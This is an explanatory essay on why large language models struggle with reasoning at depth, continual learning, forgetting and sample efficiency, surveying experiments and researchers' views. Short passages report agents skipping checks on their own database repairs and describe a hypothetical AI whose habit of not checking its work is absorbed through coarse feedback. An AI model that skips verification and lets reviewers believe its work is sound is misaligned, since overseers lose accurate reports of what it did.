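Some researchers still treat a sudden collapse as evidence of shallow thinking. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles. On the Tower of Hanoi, all but Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 failed entirely at the fourth level of difficulty. The researchers had assumed beforehand that performance would decline gradually if the models were genuinely reasoning and drop abruptly if they were relying on rules of thumb. They found abrupt drops and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb.

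A sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that a model can't reason. The paper itself notes, when describing the puzzle, that a constant error rate per move would produce the same collapse. A system that understood the method perfectly but made one mistake every hundred moves would fail the paper's test for reasoning, as would a tired person working by hand.

Accumulated slips don't explain all the failures either. To fail 95% of the time on an 11-trip River Crossing puzzle, a model would have to get about one trip in four wrong, which is too many errors to be slips. The models Apple tested must have had some trouble working out what to do or keeping track of the rules. A constant rate of slips also doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10, or why reasoning gets shorter as puzzles get harder. Context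 anxiety may account for the shorter reasoning, though that is closer to a name for the behaviour than an explanation of it.

Apple's curves would have looked much the same under any of the suspected causes, so researchers had to run experiments to tell the causes apart. They asked for shorter answers, used solvable puzzles, altered the history given to the model, or took a vote at every move. Each change affected one suspected cause or a few. Together, the results show that the curves had several causes, in proportions that varied with the puzzle and the model.

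Newer models still fail when they have to do enough computation without running code. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on randomly generated logical formulas, which the models can't have memorised. Given the first part of a formula and some data, the models had to work out the next term. With 15 terms already known, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus got 6. With 255, Sol got 1 out of 100 right and Opus got none. When they could write and run code, Sol got 44 out of 50 right at that length, counting four server failures as wrong, and Opus got 49. The models can't have recalled these programs from memory, as they could have with the famous program in Lawsen's 15-disk test. Apple's team had asked how a model that can't carry out steps reliably could be expected to write complex code. At least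 on this task, the models could write code to solve problems they couldn't reliably work through themselves.

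## The missing ability to learn on the job

A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, so solving a hard problem on Monday doesn't by itself make the model better at similar problems on Tuesday. Many people in the field think this is the main thing that separates LLMs from general intelligence.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, made the best-known case for this view in a June 2025 essay on his podcast's website. He had probably spent over a hundred hours building small LLM tools to tidy automatic transcripts, pick clips to post on Twitter and help him write essays. LLMs should be good at these short, self-contained, text-in, text-out tasks, but Patel rated their work five out of ten. He blamed their failure to improve with practice rather than a lack of intelligence. He thought a model might well start out better than an average person, but his human editors had become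 extremely good by noticing small things about the audience and about him.

Patel compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and writing notes for the next, who has never touched a saxophone either. No student learns to play this way, however good the notes get. He did see models learn within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model's suggestions for the next one became good, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Summaries of a session kept only part of what the model had learned. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, would undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it.

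He concluded that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

The diagnosis spread quickly. Altman made his remark about continuous learning at the GPT-5 launch two months later, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel on the podcast some months after that. Transformer's January 2026 news article *Teaching AI to learn* reports more optimism at Anthropic, where chief executive Dario Amodei thought the problem was "not as difficult as it seems" and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

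Patel's examples show that the failure is real but are weaker evidence about its cause. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that something other than the inability to learn on the job limits models at most useful tasks. In programming, for instance, models at the time couldn't match a person given three hours, which is too short to learn much on the job. He also thought that a little extra training would probably fix the models' failures at Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet made such training easy to do.

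Models have since become far more capable, which gives some indication of who was right. If general weakness had been the main limit, they should have become better at editing too. But Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still complained in November that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". However, a sponsor's message with Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes an AI agent that consults a file of his preferences, suggests edits and picks candidate clips. The message is an advertisement, but picking clips was one of the tasks he had complained about, and the preferences file is much like the notes for the next saxophone student.

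### Four abilities under one name

"Continual learning" covers several abilities, which a video editor's work can illustrate:

- Remembering facts, such as how a guest pronounces her name.
- Gaining skill, so that the cuts in autumn are better than the cuts in spring.
- Adapting to one user, which here means learning what Patel finds boring.
- Merging what many copies learn from many users into one model.

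Patel expects the most from models pooling the experience of all their copies, which no human editor can do. A model that did this would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks it might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further advance in algorithms.

People also disagree about what would count as a solution. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told *Transformer* that a system would have to gather its own training data from arbitrary experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and add the new knowledge without overwriting the old. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, a founder of the start-up Engram wants to build knowledge of each new task or workplace into the model's weights. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* describes a hypothetical remote worker that remembers a task from 200 days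 ago and why it went wrong. Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, expects further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning "for free". *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies the term to a system whose weights never change.

Some systems improve with use by storing notes, so Douglas's forecast for 2026 has come true by the loosest of these standards, but nobody has met Liu's standard.

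### Why new lessons damage old ones

The obvious solution is to keep training the model while people use it. A network with only two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. Suppose it computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and has learned, with both weights at 1, that the input (1, 1) should give 2. Now it has to learn that (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero in the new example, w₂ makes no difference to the error, so training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The new answer is right, but (1, 1) now gives 4. The network has room for both lessons: w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 gets both right, and training on the two examples together would find that setting. Training on the new example alone never moves w₂, so it can't get there.

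Training a neural network on new data can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers first saw it in small networks more than 35 years ago. LLMs have billions of weights, but their abilities still share those weights, so they can forget in the same way. Mixing old training data with the new reduces the damage. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" using ideas from an algorithm called continual backprop.

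Forgetting is still a problem in commercial practice. In a September 2026 conversation reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, told Patel that a model repeatedly updated for one company or task starts to lose its earlier general abilities after some hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning does less damage because it changes the weights very little, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

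*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about company finances, and then about biology, with 500 examples of each. The worst forgetting came from a method that rewrites the model's instructions and leaves its weights unchanged. This method had improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was lost during the biology stage. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't by itself prevent forgetting, because repeatedly revising a short set of instructions for the newest task can also remove advice about earlier ones.

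Only a form of self-distillation finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. In this method, the model learns the new task while training also keeps its predictions close to those of its previous version. But this constraint seems to have hurt when the facts changed. The researchers trained the model on facts that differed between four monthly copies of Wikipedia, tested it on both changed and unchanged facts, and scored its answers from 0 to 1. With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. Rewriting the instructions gave the best score on changed facts, but it was only 0.24, and the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

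Reinforcement learning handled the changed facts better than the other methods that update weights, but it did badly at predicting from annual reports whether a company's shares would rise. The feedback on that task is very noisy, as is much of the feedback in an ordinary job. No method was good at everything. These results come from one small model, and the ranking might be different for a large one.

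Apart from the risk of forgetting, developers have safety reasons to freeze a model. If it learned from every conversation, users could teach it to be abusive, and safety tests done before its release might no longer apply.

### The reversal curse

Even an update that does no damage may teach a model less than a person would learn from the same sentence. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund and colleagues invented people, such as a composer named Uriah Hawthorne, and trained GPT-3 further on many paraphrases of a sentence about each. When the sentences put the description before the name, the model could supply the name from the description about 97% of the time, but its accuracy was close to zero when it had to supply the description from the name.

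The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. People describe Pfeiffer as Cruise's mother far more often than they describe Cruise as Pfeiffer's son, which could explain this gap. It can't explain the gap for the invented people, because the researchers controlled everything the model read about them.

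Berglund and colleagues suggested that the cause lies in how training updates the weights. For a sentence of the form "A is B", training raises P(B | A), the probability of B after the model has read A. By Bayes' rule,

P(A | B) = P(B | A) · P(A) / P(B)

so anyone who comes to think B more likely given A should normally also think A more likely given B. But training adjusts only what the network does after reading A. Nothing in the sentence requires it to predict A from B, so no update makes it better at that.

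The problem mostly disappears when the sentence is in the context window, where the model can read A and B together. Lampinen and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Google's Gemini the same invented facts, either in its context or through further training, and tested whether it could reverse them or draw simple logical conclusions. It generally did better when the facts were in its context, and by a wide margin on reversals. They then had a model write out what followed from the facts and added those inferences to the training data, which removed much of the disadvantage of training.

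That repair is encouraging because the model supplied the missing inferences itself, whereas people had to give Bai's small multiplication network the column totals. It requires extra computation for every new fact, though. It's also unclear how a model would select which inferences to write out after six months in an office, where the useful connections may link events that happened weeks apart.

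### Leaving the lessons in the context window

Models generalise well from context, so the simplest workaround is to keep everything in the context. Full attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, which takes about n²/2 comparisons for n tokens. Ten times as much text therefore takes about 100 times as much computation for attention. Developers have variants that need less computation because they skip some comparisons or compress older material.

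Memory is also a problem, although memory use grows only in proportion to the text. A model stores intermediate results for each token in its context so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, this takes 320 kilobytes a token, as Patel notes in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space of the model's own weights. Patel puts an hour of video at roughly a million tokens. A video editor who watched footage for eight hours a day would get through about a thousand hours in six months, or a billion tokens, and the same model would need 320 terabytes to keep all of it in context. Nobody would keep every frame, but choosing what to discard requires knowing what matters, and finding that out is much of learning a job.

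Over shorter periods, context works better than the alternatives. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, series of related tasks: fixing bugs in one code repository, using one suite of apps, taking measurements in a simulated laboratory, and repairing queries to one database. They scored the model on each of the 109 tasks before it could learn from that task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks.

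| What carried over from earlier tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.8% |
| Weight changes from self-distillation | 27.1% |
| Weight changes from reinforcement learning | 37.0% |
| Successful past attempts, kept in context | 49.4% |
| Past attempts in context and reinforcement learning | 51.6% |

This experiment comes close to testing Patel's diagnosis. Giving the models the experience they lacked eliminated a large share of the failures. But almost half the attempts still failed, so lack of experience wasn't the only problem, which fits Greenblatt's objection. The series were also short, between 21 and 44 tasks, so they resemble an employee's first weeks more than the first six months. On the longest series, which consisted of database queries, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as context alone.

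Having past attempts in its context also made the model careless. It stopped looking up documentation it had already seen, which saved time, but it increasingly submitted database repairs without first running a query to test them. Adding reinforcement learning restored most of the checking.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested leading commercial models and found that simply keeping the history in context worked better than using systems designed to manage memory, though neither approach worked very well. The models often inferred too much from the latest thing they had seen, or failed to reuse what they had learned earlier.

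### Notes, and more frequent retraining

When the history no longer fits in the context, a model can write notes to itself, and software can put them back in later. Memory in current chatbots works this way. The article in Transformer compares it to the film *Memento*, whose hero can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

A model could keep adding notes on its work for weeks before they fill its context window. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a hypothetical model with a context window of a million tokens that does ten tasks a day. Each task takes up to 500,000 tokens and leaves 1,000 tokens of notes, so the notes fill the other half of the window after 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can inherit the notes and compress them. If this kept happening, an AI worker might never run out of room for notes.

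Another option is to retrieve only the notes relevant to the current question. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) shows that the model then reads about the same amount of text however many notes there are, whereas a file that only grows gives it more to read for every question. The risk is retrieving the wrong notes. Pathways AI complains that Claude's memory would end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how they were relevant to the user's job search.

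Giving agents a memory of earlier attempts has had mixed results. In *Learning on the Job*, agents stored corrections and the outcomes of their past attempts. With this memory, Mistral Large had 2.6 times as many first-try successes as with a fixed collection of documents, and could solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. This is consistent with the findings of Asawa and colleagues, who compared memory systems with a full history rather than a fixed collection. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a file of advice drawn from earlier attempts raised a model's success rate on three-step Gmail jobs from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step jobs, the success rate was close to zero with or without the file.

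Notes seem to work best for facts and stated preferences. The saxophone comparison is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words, such as timing a cut, though a model that can already edit competently is unlike a student who has never held a saxophone.

Frequent retraining has nearly the opposite strengths. The coding company Cursor has a model that handles over 400 million requests a day, suggesting edits and learning from which ones programmers accept. Cursor also tests a new version of another model, Composer, every five hours and releases it if it has improved. This method combines lessons from many users, but they all teach the model the same thing. A single company produces far too little data for it, because a model needs many more examples to learn through weight updates than a person needs to learn.

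Developers can instead train a small set of additional weights for each customer and leave the main network unchanged. This technique, called low-rank adaptation, takes little compute, and each set of weights needs about as much storage as a short phone video. It works for modest changes but not for large new skills.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, discussed the pace of retraining with Patel, O'Neill and Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra. According to 张, the three researchers expect new models to come out weekly, then daily, then hourly, and would consider continual learning solved at that point. But Millidge also said that a model trained repeatedly from the same base eventually stops improving, and developers have to start again with a new one.

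### Models that change while they work

Test-time training updates a model's weights by taking a training step on the text it is currently handling. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, storing what the model learns in its weights keeps the memory it needs from growing with the length of the text, but the provider then has to run a slightly different model for each user instead of one shared copy for everyone. That could be worthwhile for a coding agent in a long session, but hardly for a single question.

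The version in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* showed almost no improvement on any series of tasks. It discards its changes after each input, so it could not accumulate anything, and the result is weak evidence about versions that keep their changes.

Google has designed networks that update part of themselves. Titans, from 2024, adds a small memory module that changes its weights when something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. Nested Learning, from November 2025, gives a network some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly, so new information can enter without erasing the old. HOPE, a model built this way with at most 1.3 billion weights, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. Liu thought HOPE probably just forgot a little less, and nobody had tested whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Ali Behrouz, who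 led the work, doubted it was enough.

In November 2026, a model changed its own weights without any training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), by Fan, Liu and nine colleagues, describes an open model with 27 billion weights that could access those weights, see its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and run itself. The model worked out where it was going wrong and edited the weights directly. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8% (Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Earlier that month, researchers at MIT had reported that GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

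A model that can find and repair its own weaknesses would have an important part of what Liu asks for. The model tested here isn't yet learning on the job, because every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Three of the eight sessions under the main procedure produced an edit. Three smaller models from the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them, which suggests the ability improves with scale.

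### Could a frozen model learn for years?

Amodei has suggested that longer contexts might be enough for a model to learn on the job, without any change to its weights. He argues that employees often take six months to become useful, and that if six months of experience fit into a context window, a model that learned well from context could learn the job there.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute according to Shapira's *How Friendly AI Will Become Deadly*, thinks people who propose longer contexts or better notes misunderstand the problem. They are trying to stop a model from losing track of information, while he is concerned with building new knowledge, including new ways of thinking about a subject. He argues that no system of notes would let a 15-year-old do the work of a 35-year-old expert without the 20 years in between, and that no context window could turn GPT-2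 into GPT-5.

Byrnes's main argument is that a transformer trained by imitation can't reproduce long-term learning. In his example, a network learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random weights and improving over a million rounds. A transformer is trained to predict that network's moves throughout the process, and its weights are then frozen. It may be able to imitate the player at any given stage, but to imitate the learning, it would have to reproduce, with fixed weights, what a million changes of weights did to a different network. An ideal predictor that could consider every possible program would eventually find the learning algorithm and run it, but a transformer is limited to whichever of its own possible weight settings comes closest. Byrnes thinks an LLM can likewise imitate someone who has spent a month studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics,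 but not the month of study, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of work in a field missing from its training data.

Byrnes does accept that in-context learning can substitute for a small number of weight updates. He leaves open whether a system that regularly retrained an LLM on its own experience could learn continually. If it could, the learning would come from the retraining and not from imitation.

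The argument is strong against models trained only to imitate, but current models are also trained with reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for finishing long, unfamiliar tasks can get better at learning within its context without copying another learner. In theory, a transformer that writes a long enough chain of thought can also simulate any computer, so it could carry out another network's updates in writing. But this would take an impractical amount of computation, and as with multiplication, the model might never learn the procedure in training.

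A lot depends on whether learning a job is like learning Breakout from random weights, and for most jobs it probably isn't. A model that has read thousands of books on law needs to learn how one firm does things, which is mostly facts, preferences and small adjustments. The results of Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a good part of this in context. GPT-6 Astra also learned unfamiliar games in its context with fewer actions than the typical person. Founding a new science may be much closer to Byrnes's case. Patel mentions a relevant test, which is to see how quickly a model that had read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity.

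Amodei's position is also open to the objection that skill at short tasks may not carry over to long ones. When Patel asked him why models get worse with long contexts, he replied that this can happen when developers train at short lengths and then serve the model at longer ones. Patel takes this as a sign that the skill doesn't carry over automatically. If he's right, a model may have to practise on tasks that last for months to learn in context for six months, and those tasks are slow and expensive to provide. The experiments so far cover dozens of tasks, too few to show whether learning in context continues for that long or levels off after the first few weeks.

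### Getting the lessons back into the weights

Patel returned to the question in June 2026 and argued that what a model learns on the job must eventually go into its weights. He thinks a memory that grows with every token takes too many resources, and that people learn differently, by compressing experience into intuitions and forgetting most of the details. He also finds the present arrangement wasteful, because between 30% and 50% of a laboratory's computation goes into running models for users and the models learn almost nothing from it.

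His view of the cause had changed. In 2025 he saw no obvious way to fit continual learning into LLMs. A year later he suspected the training objective, the quantity that an update after a session is meant to improve, and thought the design of the network probably wasn't the bottleneck. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* likewise argues that if methods for updating weights scale up, AGI may be closer than people expect.

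The objective that Patel favours is on-policy self-distillation. At the end of a long session there are in effect two versions of the model, a veteran with the whole session in its context and a novice without it. The novice attempts a task, and training brings its probabilities for each token closer to the veteran's. In symbols, it reduces

Σₜ KL( p(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | c, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

where x is the task, c is the session, and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is what the novice has written so far. KL measures how much the novice's distribution over the next token, on the left, differs from the veteran's, on the right. Training holds the veteran fixed. Nobody has to check the result automatically, and the novice gets a signal at every token instead of one score for the whole attempt. Patel expects it to cause less forgetting than ordinary training on a transcript, because the novice doesn't have to memorise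 everything that happened.

The experiments are less encouraging than the theory. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a form of self-distillation similar to Patel's method, in which the teacher has access to a successful attempt or feedback on a failed one. On its own, it left the model slightly worse than no learning at all. They suggest that a teacher with this extra information can favour answers that skip exploration, so the student learns to skip it too, even though it lacks the information. This doesn't refute Patel, who has much longer sessions and much stronger models in mind, but his method would have to avoid the same problem.

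His more speculative idea, which he calls dreaming, is that a model would build a simulation of its workplace and practise there, so that a little real experience could support a lot of training. A program called EfficientZero did something similar with Atari games. It learned them from two hours of real play by also playing many imagined games, and it would probably beat a human novice given the same two hours. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and a model that practised in an inaccurate simulation would learn skills that don't suit the real job.

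Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI might work alongside someone for a week and then get a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After a thumbs up, the base model would absorb what the AI had learned. But one thumbs up covers everything the AI did that week. If the AI had stopped checking its work and this happened to cause no noticeable problems, the base model could absorb that habit too.

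## The gap in learning from little data

A human trainee can learn a lot from a week's work and a little feedback, but a language model usually needs far more examples. Sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data or practice, is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. People may be thousands or even millions of times more sample-efficient than LLMs.

Large estimates of the gap tend to merge three comparisons between models and humans: learning a language from nothing, learning a new skill, such as driving, on top of what the learner already knows, and working out a rule from a handful of examples. The gap looks enormous for language, is hard to measure for skills, and has sometimes disappeared for rules.

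### Counting words and counting bytes

A child may hear about 100 million words by the age of 13. A model with 20 trillion tokens of training data is trained on about 150,000 times as many words, if a token is three quarters of a word. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel assumes that people hear and read 2,000 words an hour, which gives about 200 million by adulthood. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a millionfold.

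Yann LeCun counts what a child sees instead. As Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, reports, he assumes that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that each eye has about a million nerve fibres, each carrying one byte a second. Both eyes together then carry 2 megabytes a second, and the total is

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

or 115 terabytes. At two bytes per token, 20 trillion tokens take up only 40 terabytes, so the child has received almost three times as much data as the model.

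LeCun's estimate used to be ten times higher. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from March 2024, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checked this and found a figure nearer 2 megabytes. The choice of what to count matters even more:

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Who receives more |
|---|---|---|---|
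| Words heard by about 13 | 100 million | 20 trillion tokens | Model, 200,000 times |
| All senses to adulthood, as tokens (Patel) | roughly 100 billion | 20 trillion tokens | Model, 200 times |
| Vision to age four, at 2 MB a second | 115 TB | 40 TB | Child, 3 times |
| Vision to age four, at 20 MB a second | 1,150 TB | 40 TB | Child, 29 times |

Counting raw bytes overstates how much a child has to learn from, because most of what the eye sends in one second repeats what it sent the second before. More directly, if rich senses explained why people need so few words, people who lacked a sense should be much less intelligent. By LeCun's count, someone blind from birth has received no data, yet blind people are as intelligent as anyone else. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*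 makes the same objection, though in its view losing a sense does harm some language skills.

This is strong evidence that the quantity of sensory data doesn't explain the gap. It's weaker evidence that text alone is enough, since blind and deaf people still touch things, move around, and see or feel the results of their actions.

The word count is also a flawed measure of sample efficiency, because it compares how much language the two learners received rather than how much they needed. A model that has read 20 trillion tokens knows far more law and chemistry than any 13-year-old, and some of those tokens went towards learning these subjects.

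The BabyLM Challenge is a fairer comparison, because it gives models about as much language as a child gets. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes the first round, in which entrants trained models on 10 million or 100 million words, drawn partly from speech to children, transcribed dialogue and children's books. A third track allowed 100 million words plus unlimited data other than language. The organisers tested the models' grammar, how well they could be trained further for language understanding, and which kinds of generalisation they favoured. The winning entries used a modified BERT, a language model from 2018, and outscored models trained on trillions of words.

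So a network can learn much of English grammar from the number of words a child encounters, which makes the 200,000-fold figure a bad estimate of the gap for grammar. The tests didn't measure whether a model can hold a conversation or follow an argument, as a 13-year-old can, and nobody has an equally good test for the rest of what a child learns.

### Learning to drive and learning to program

Driving is the usual example of a new skill. Patel assumes a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles without a driver, which at 30 miles an hour is 6.7 million hours, about 330,000 times as much. But the teenager has also spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects move and what pedestrians do. If those hours count as practice, Waymo's total is only about 70 times larger. Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its supervised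 self-driving software, and the same calculation gives a ratio of about 3,600. Patel, who also counts the teenager's childhood, estimates a ratio of at least a thousand to ten thousand.

Part of this gap comes from the limits of the car's computer. Smaller networks need more data to reach the same performance, and a driving network has to run on board. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion weights at four bits each. Byrnes, who doubts that frozen models can keep learning, argues convincingly that this limit and what people learn in childhood don't explain the whole gap. Nobody has a general learning algorithm that could spend the equivalent of 18 years on videos, books and virtual worlds, then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, using it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did.

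Sutskever thinks the problem goes deeper than the number of examples. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, from November 2025, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. He described asking a model to fix a bug and having it introduce a second one. When the user pointed out the second bug, the model brought back the first, and it could keep alternating between the two. He found it hard to see how a model that did so well on difficult tests could also make these mistakes.

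Sutskever described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, but more extreme. Companies collect every competition problem they can find, generate variations and train on those too. They may also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would explain why high scores don't carry over to ordinary work.

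If that part of Sutskever's account is right, performance should fall further the less a task resembles the training tasks, and outsiders could check this. But when Patel asked what the second student had before the 100 hours, Sutskever said it was the "it" factor, which names the difference but doesn't explain it.

Patel then asked how training would have to change. Sutskever said that he had many opinions about this but couldn't discuss them freely. He hasn't published his explanation, so other researchers can't test it. He believes that some principle of machine learning would close the gap, since people show that it can be done, but he allowed that human neurons might do more computation than researchers think, which would make the gap harder to close. His company had raised $3 billion to pursue its own ideas, so he had reasons both to believe in such a principle and to keep it to himself.

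His claim also fits training better than it fits learning in context. A leading model can often learn an unfamiliar notation from one example, and GPT-6 Astra beat the typical person at ARC's games. A commenter on Patel's essay suggests that learning a language in context is a more realistic measure of sample efficiency than predicting text, and that LLMs seem much better at it than people. But models don't retain what they learn this way after the context ends.

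### Evolution as earlier training

One explanation is that evolution did most of the training before birth. A newborn would resemble a pretrained model, and it would be unfair to count only the data from a single lifetime when comparing people with models. If this is right, people should learn fastest the skills that were useful to their ancestors. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement. He thinks that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his time at home. But people also reliably learn mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared them. He takes this as a sign that people have a better way of learning.

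The genome is also too small to hold a trained network. Patel gives its size as 3 gigabytes, but its 3 billion or so positions, with four possible letters at each, would fit in about 750 megabytes. A leading model takes up terabytes. Evolution could still have supplied the rules of learning and some instincts about what deserves attention. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) collects examples from research on infants. Babies prefer faces and voices. Their eyesight is blurry at first and their muscles tend to move together, which reduces how much they have to learn at once.

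Patel's strongest objection is that evolution can't explain why a pretrained model still needs so much data for each new skill. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. The objection is a little overstated, because a model can also pick up a language's rules from a manual in its context.

People rely heavily on prior knowledge when they learn a new video game. Dubey and colleagues (2018) had people play a simple platform game, then versions that disguised familiar cues, for instance by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks. When all the main visual cues about objects were hidden, the average time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Most of the disguises barely affected a reinforcement learning program tested on a smaller game of the same kind, because it had never used those cues. The gap between people and programs in such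 games is therefore smaller when people can't use their prior knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that knowledge evolved and how much people learned in childhood.

### Better learning rules, or a bigger network

Perhaps the brain learns more from each experience. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a score, and that single score is used to train every step. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, much as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever thinks a teenage driver has a very robust value function, perhaps one that depends on emotions. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man remained articulate and could solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks.

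Sutskever also says that anything a model can do with a value function, it can do without one, only more slowly. If so, lacking a good one would make training more expensive but would not strictly be an obstacle.

If learning rules are the cause, better training methods should get far more out of the same data. Several experiments have found gains, all of them much smaller than the gap:

- Reading the same text up to four times lowers a model's loss almost as much as having four times as much text.
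- Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write one document when given a related one, then used it to generate extra training text from a fixed collection. For networks with 3 and 6 billion weights, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought.
- Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 160 million tokens of patterns from cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to a hidden rule. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting with ten times as much web text helped less, which suggests that practice at inferring rules was what mattered.

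Gains have been larger in games. EfficientZero V2, a successor to the program that practised Atari in imagined games, beat the human reference score on 15 of 26 games after about two hours of real play. On Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 against a human score of about 70,000. Learning a model of the environment clearly reduces the experience a program needs, but Atari games are far simpler than most of what people learn.

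A larger network would also learn more from each token. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion weights, so a network the size of the brain might seem likely to match its efficiency. The scaling law L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ suggests that it wouldn't. When a laboratory divides its computation between network size and data in the best way, the two terms satisfy

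a · A/Nᵃ = b · B/Dᵇ

An infinitely large network would remove the term A/Nᵃ. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1 + b/a without raising the loss, so the amount of data needed would fall by a factor of

(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the values Hoffmann and colleagues found in their 2022 "Chinchilla" study, this is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10 and concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve.

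The calculation is a good reason not to expect size alone to close the gap, though it extends a formula far beyond the networks that researchers fitted it to. Commenters on the essay also point out that the calculation measures how well a model predicts text, which people do worse than LLMs. A modest fall in loss could bring a much larger improvement in learning from a few examples, as it has with other abilities.

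### Choosing what to learn from

Children choose much of their experience, while a model in pretraining reads whatever its developers supply. Choosing can, in principle, greatly reduce the amount of data a learner needs. If an oven has 1,000 settings and bread burns at every setting above a certain one, a baker who chooses which setting to try, halving the range each time, finds the limit in about 10 loaves, while a baker who tries settings at random needs about 1,500 on average to be sure of it.

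Dupoux and colleagues propose a system with one part that learns by observing, another that learns by acting, and a controller that switches between them. The observing part could identify where its predictions are poor, and the acting part could collect the missing data. Currently, engineers decide what data to collect. The researchers describe their design as a blueprint and haven't built it, so it isn't yet evidence that humans need less data because they choose what to learn from.

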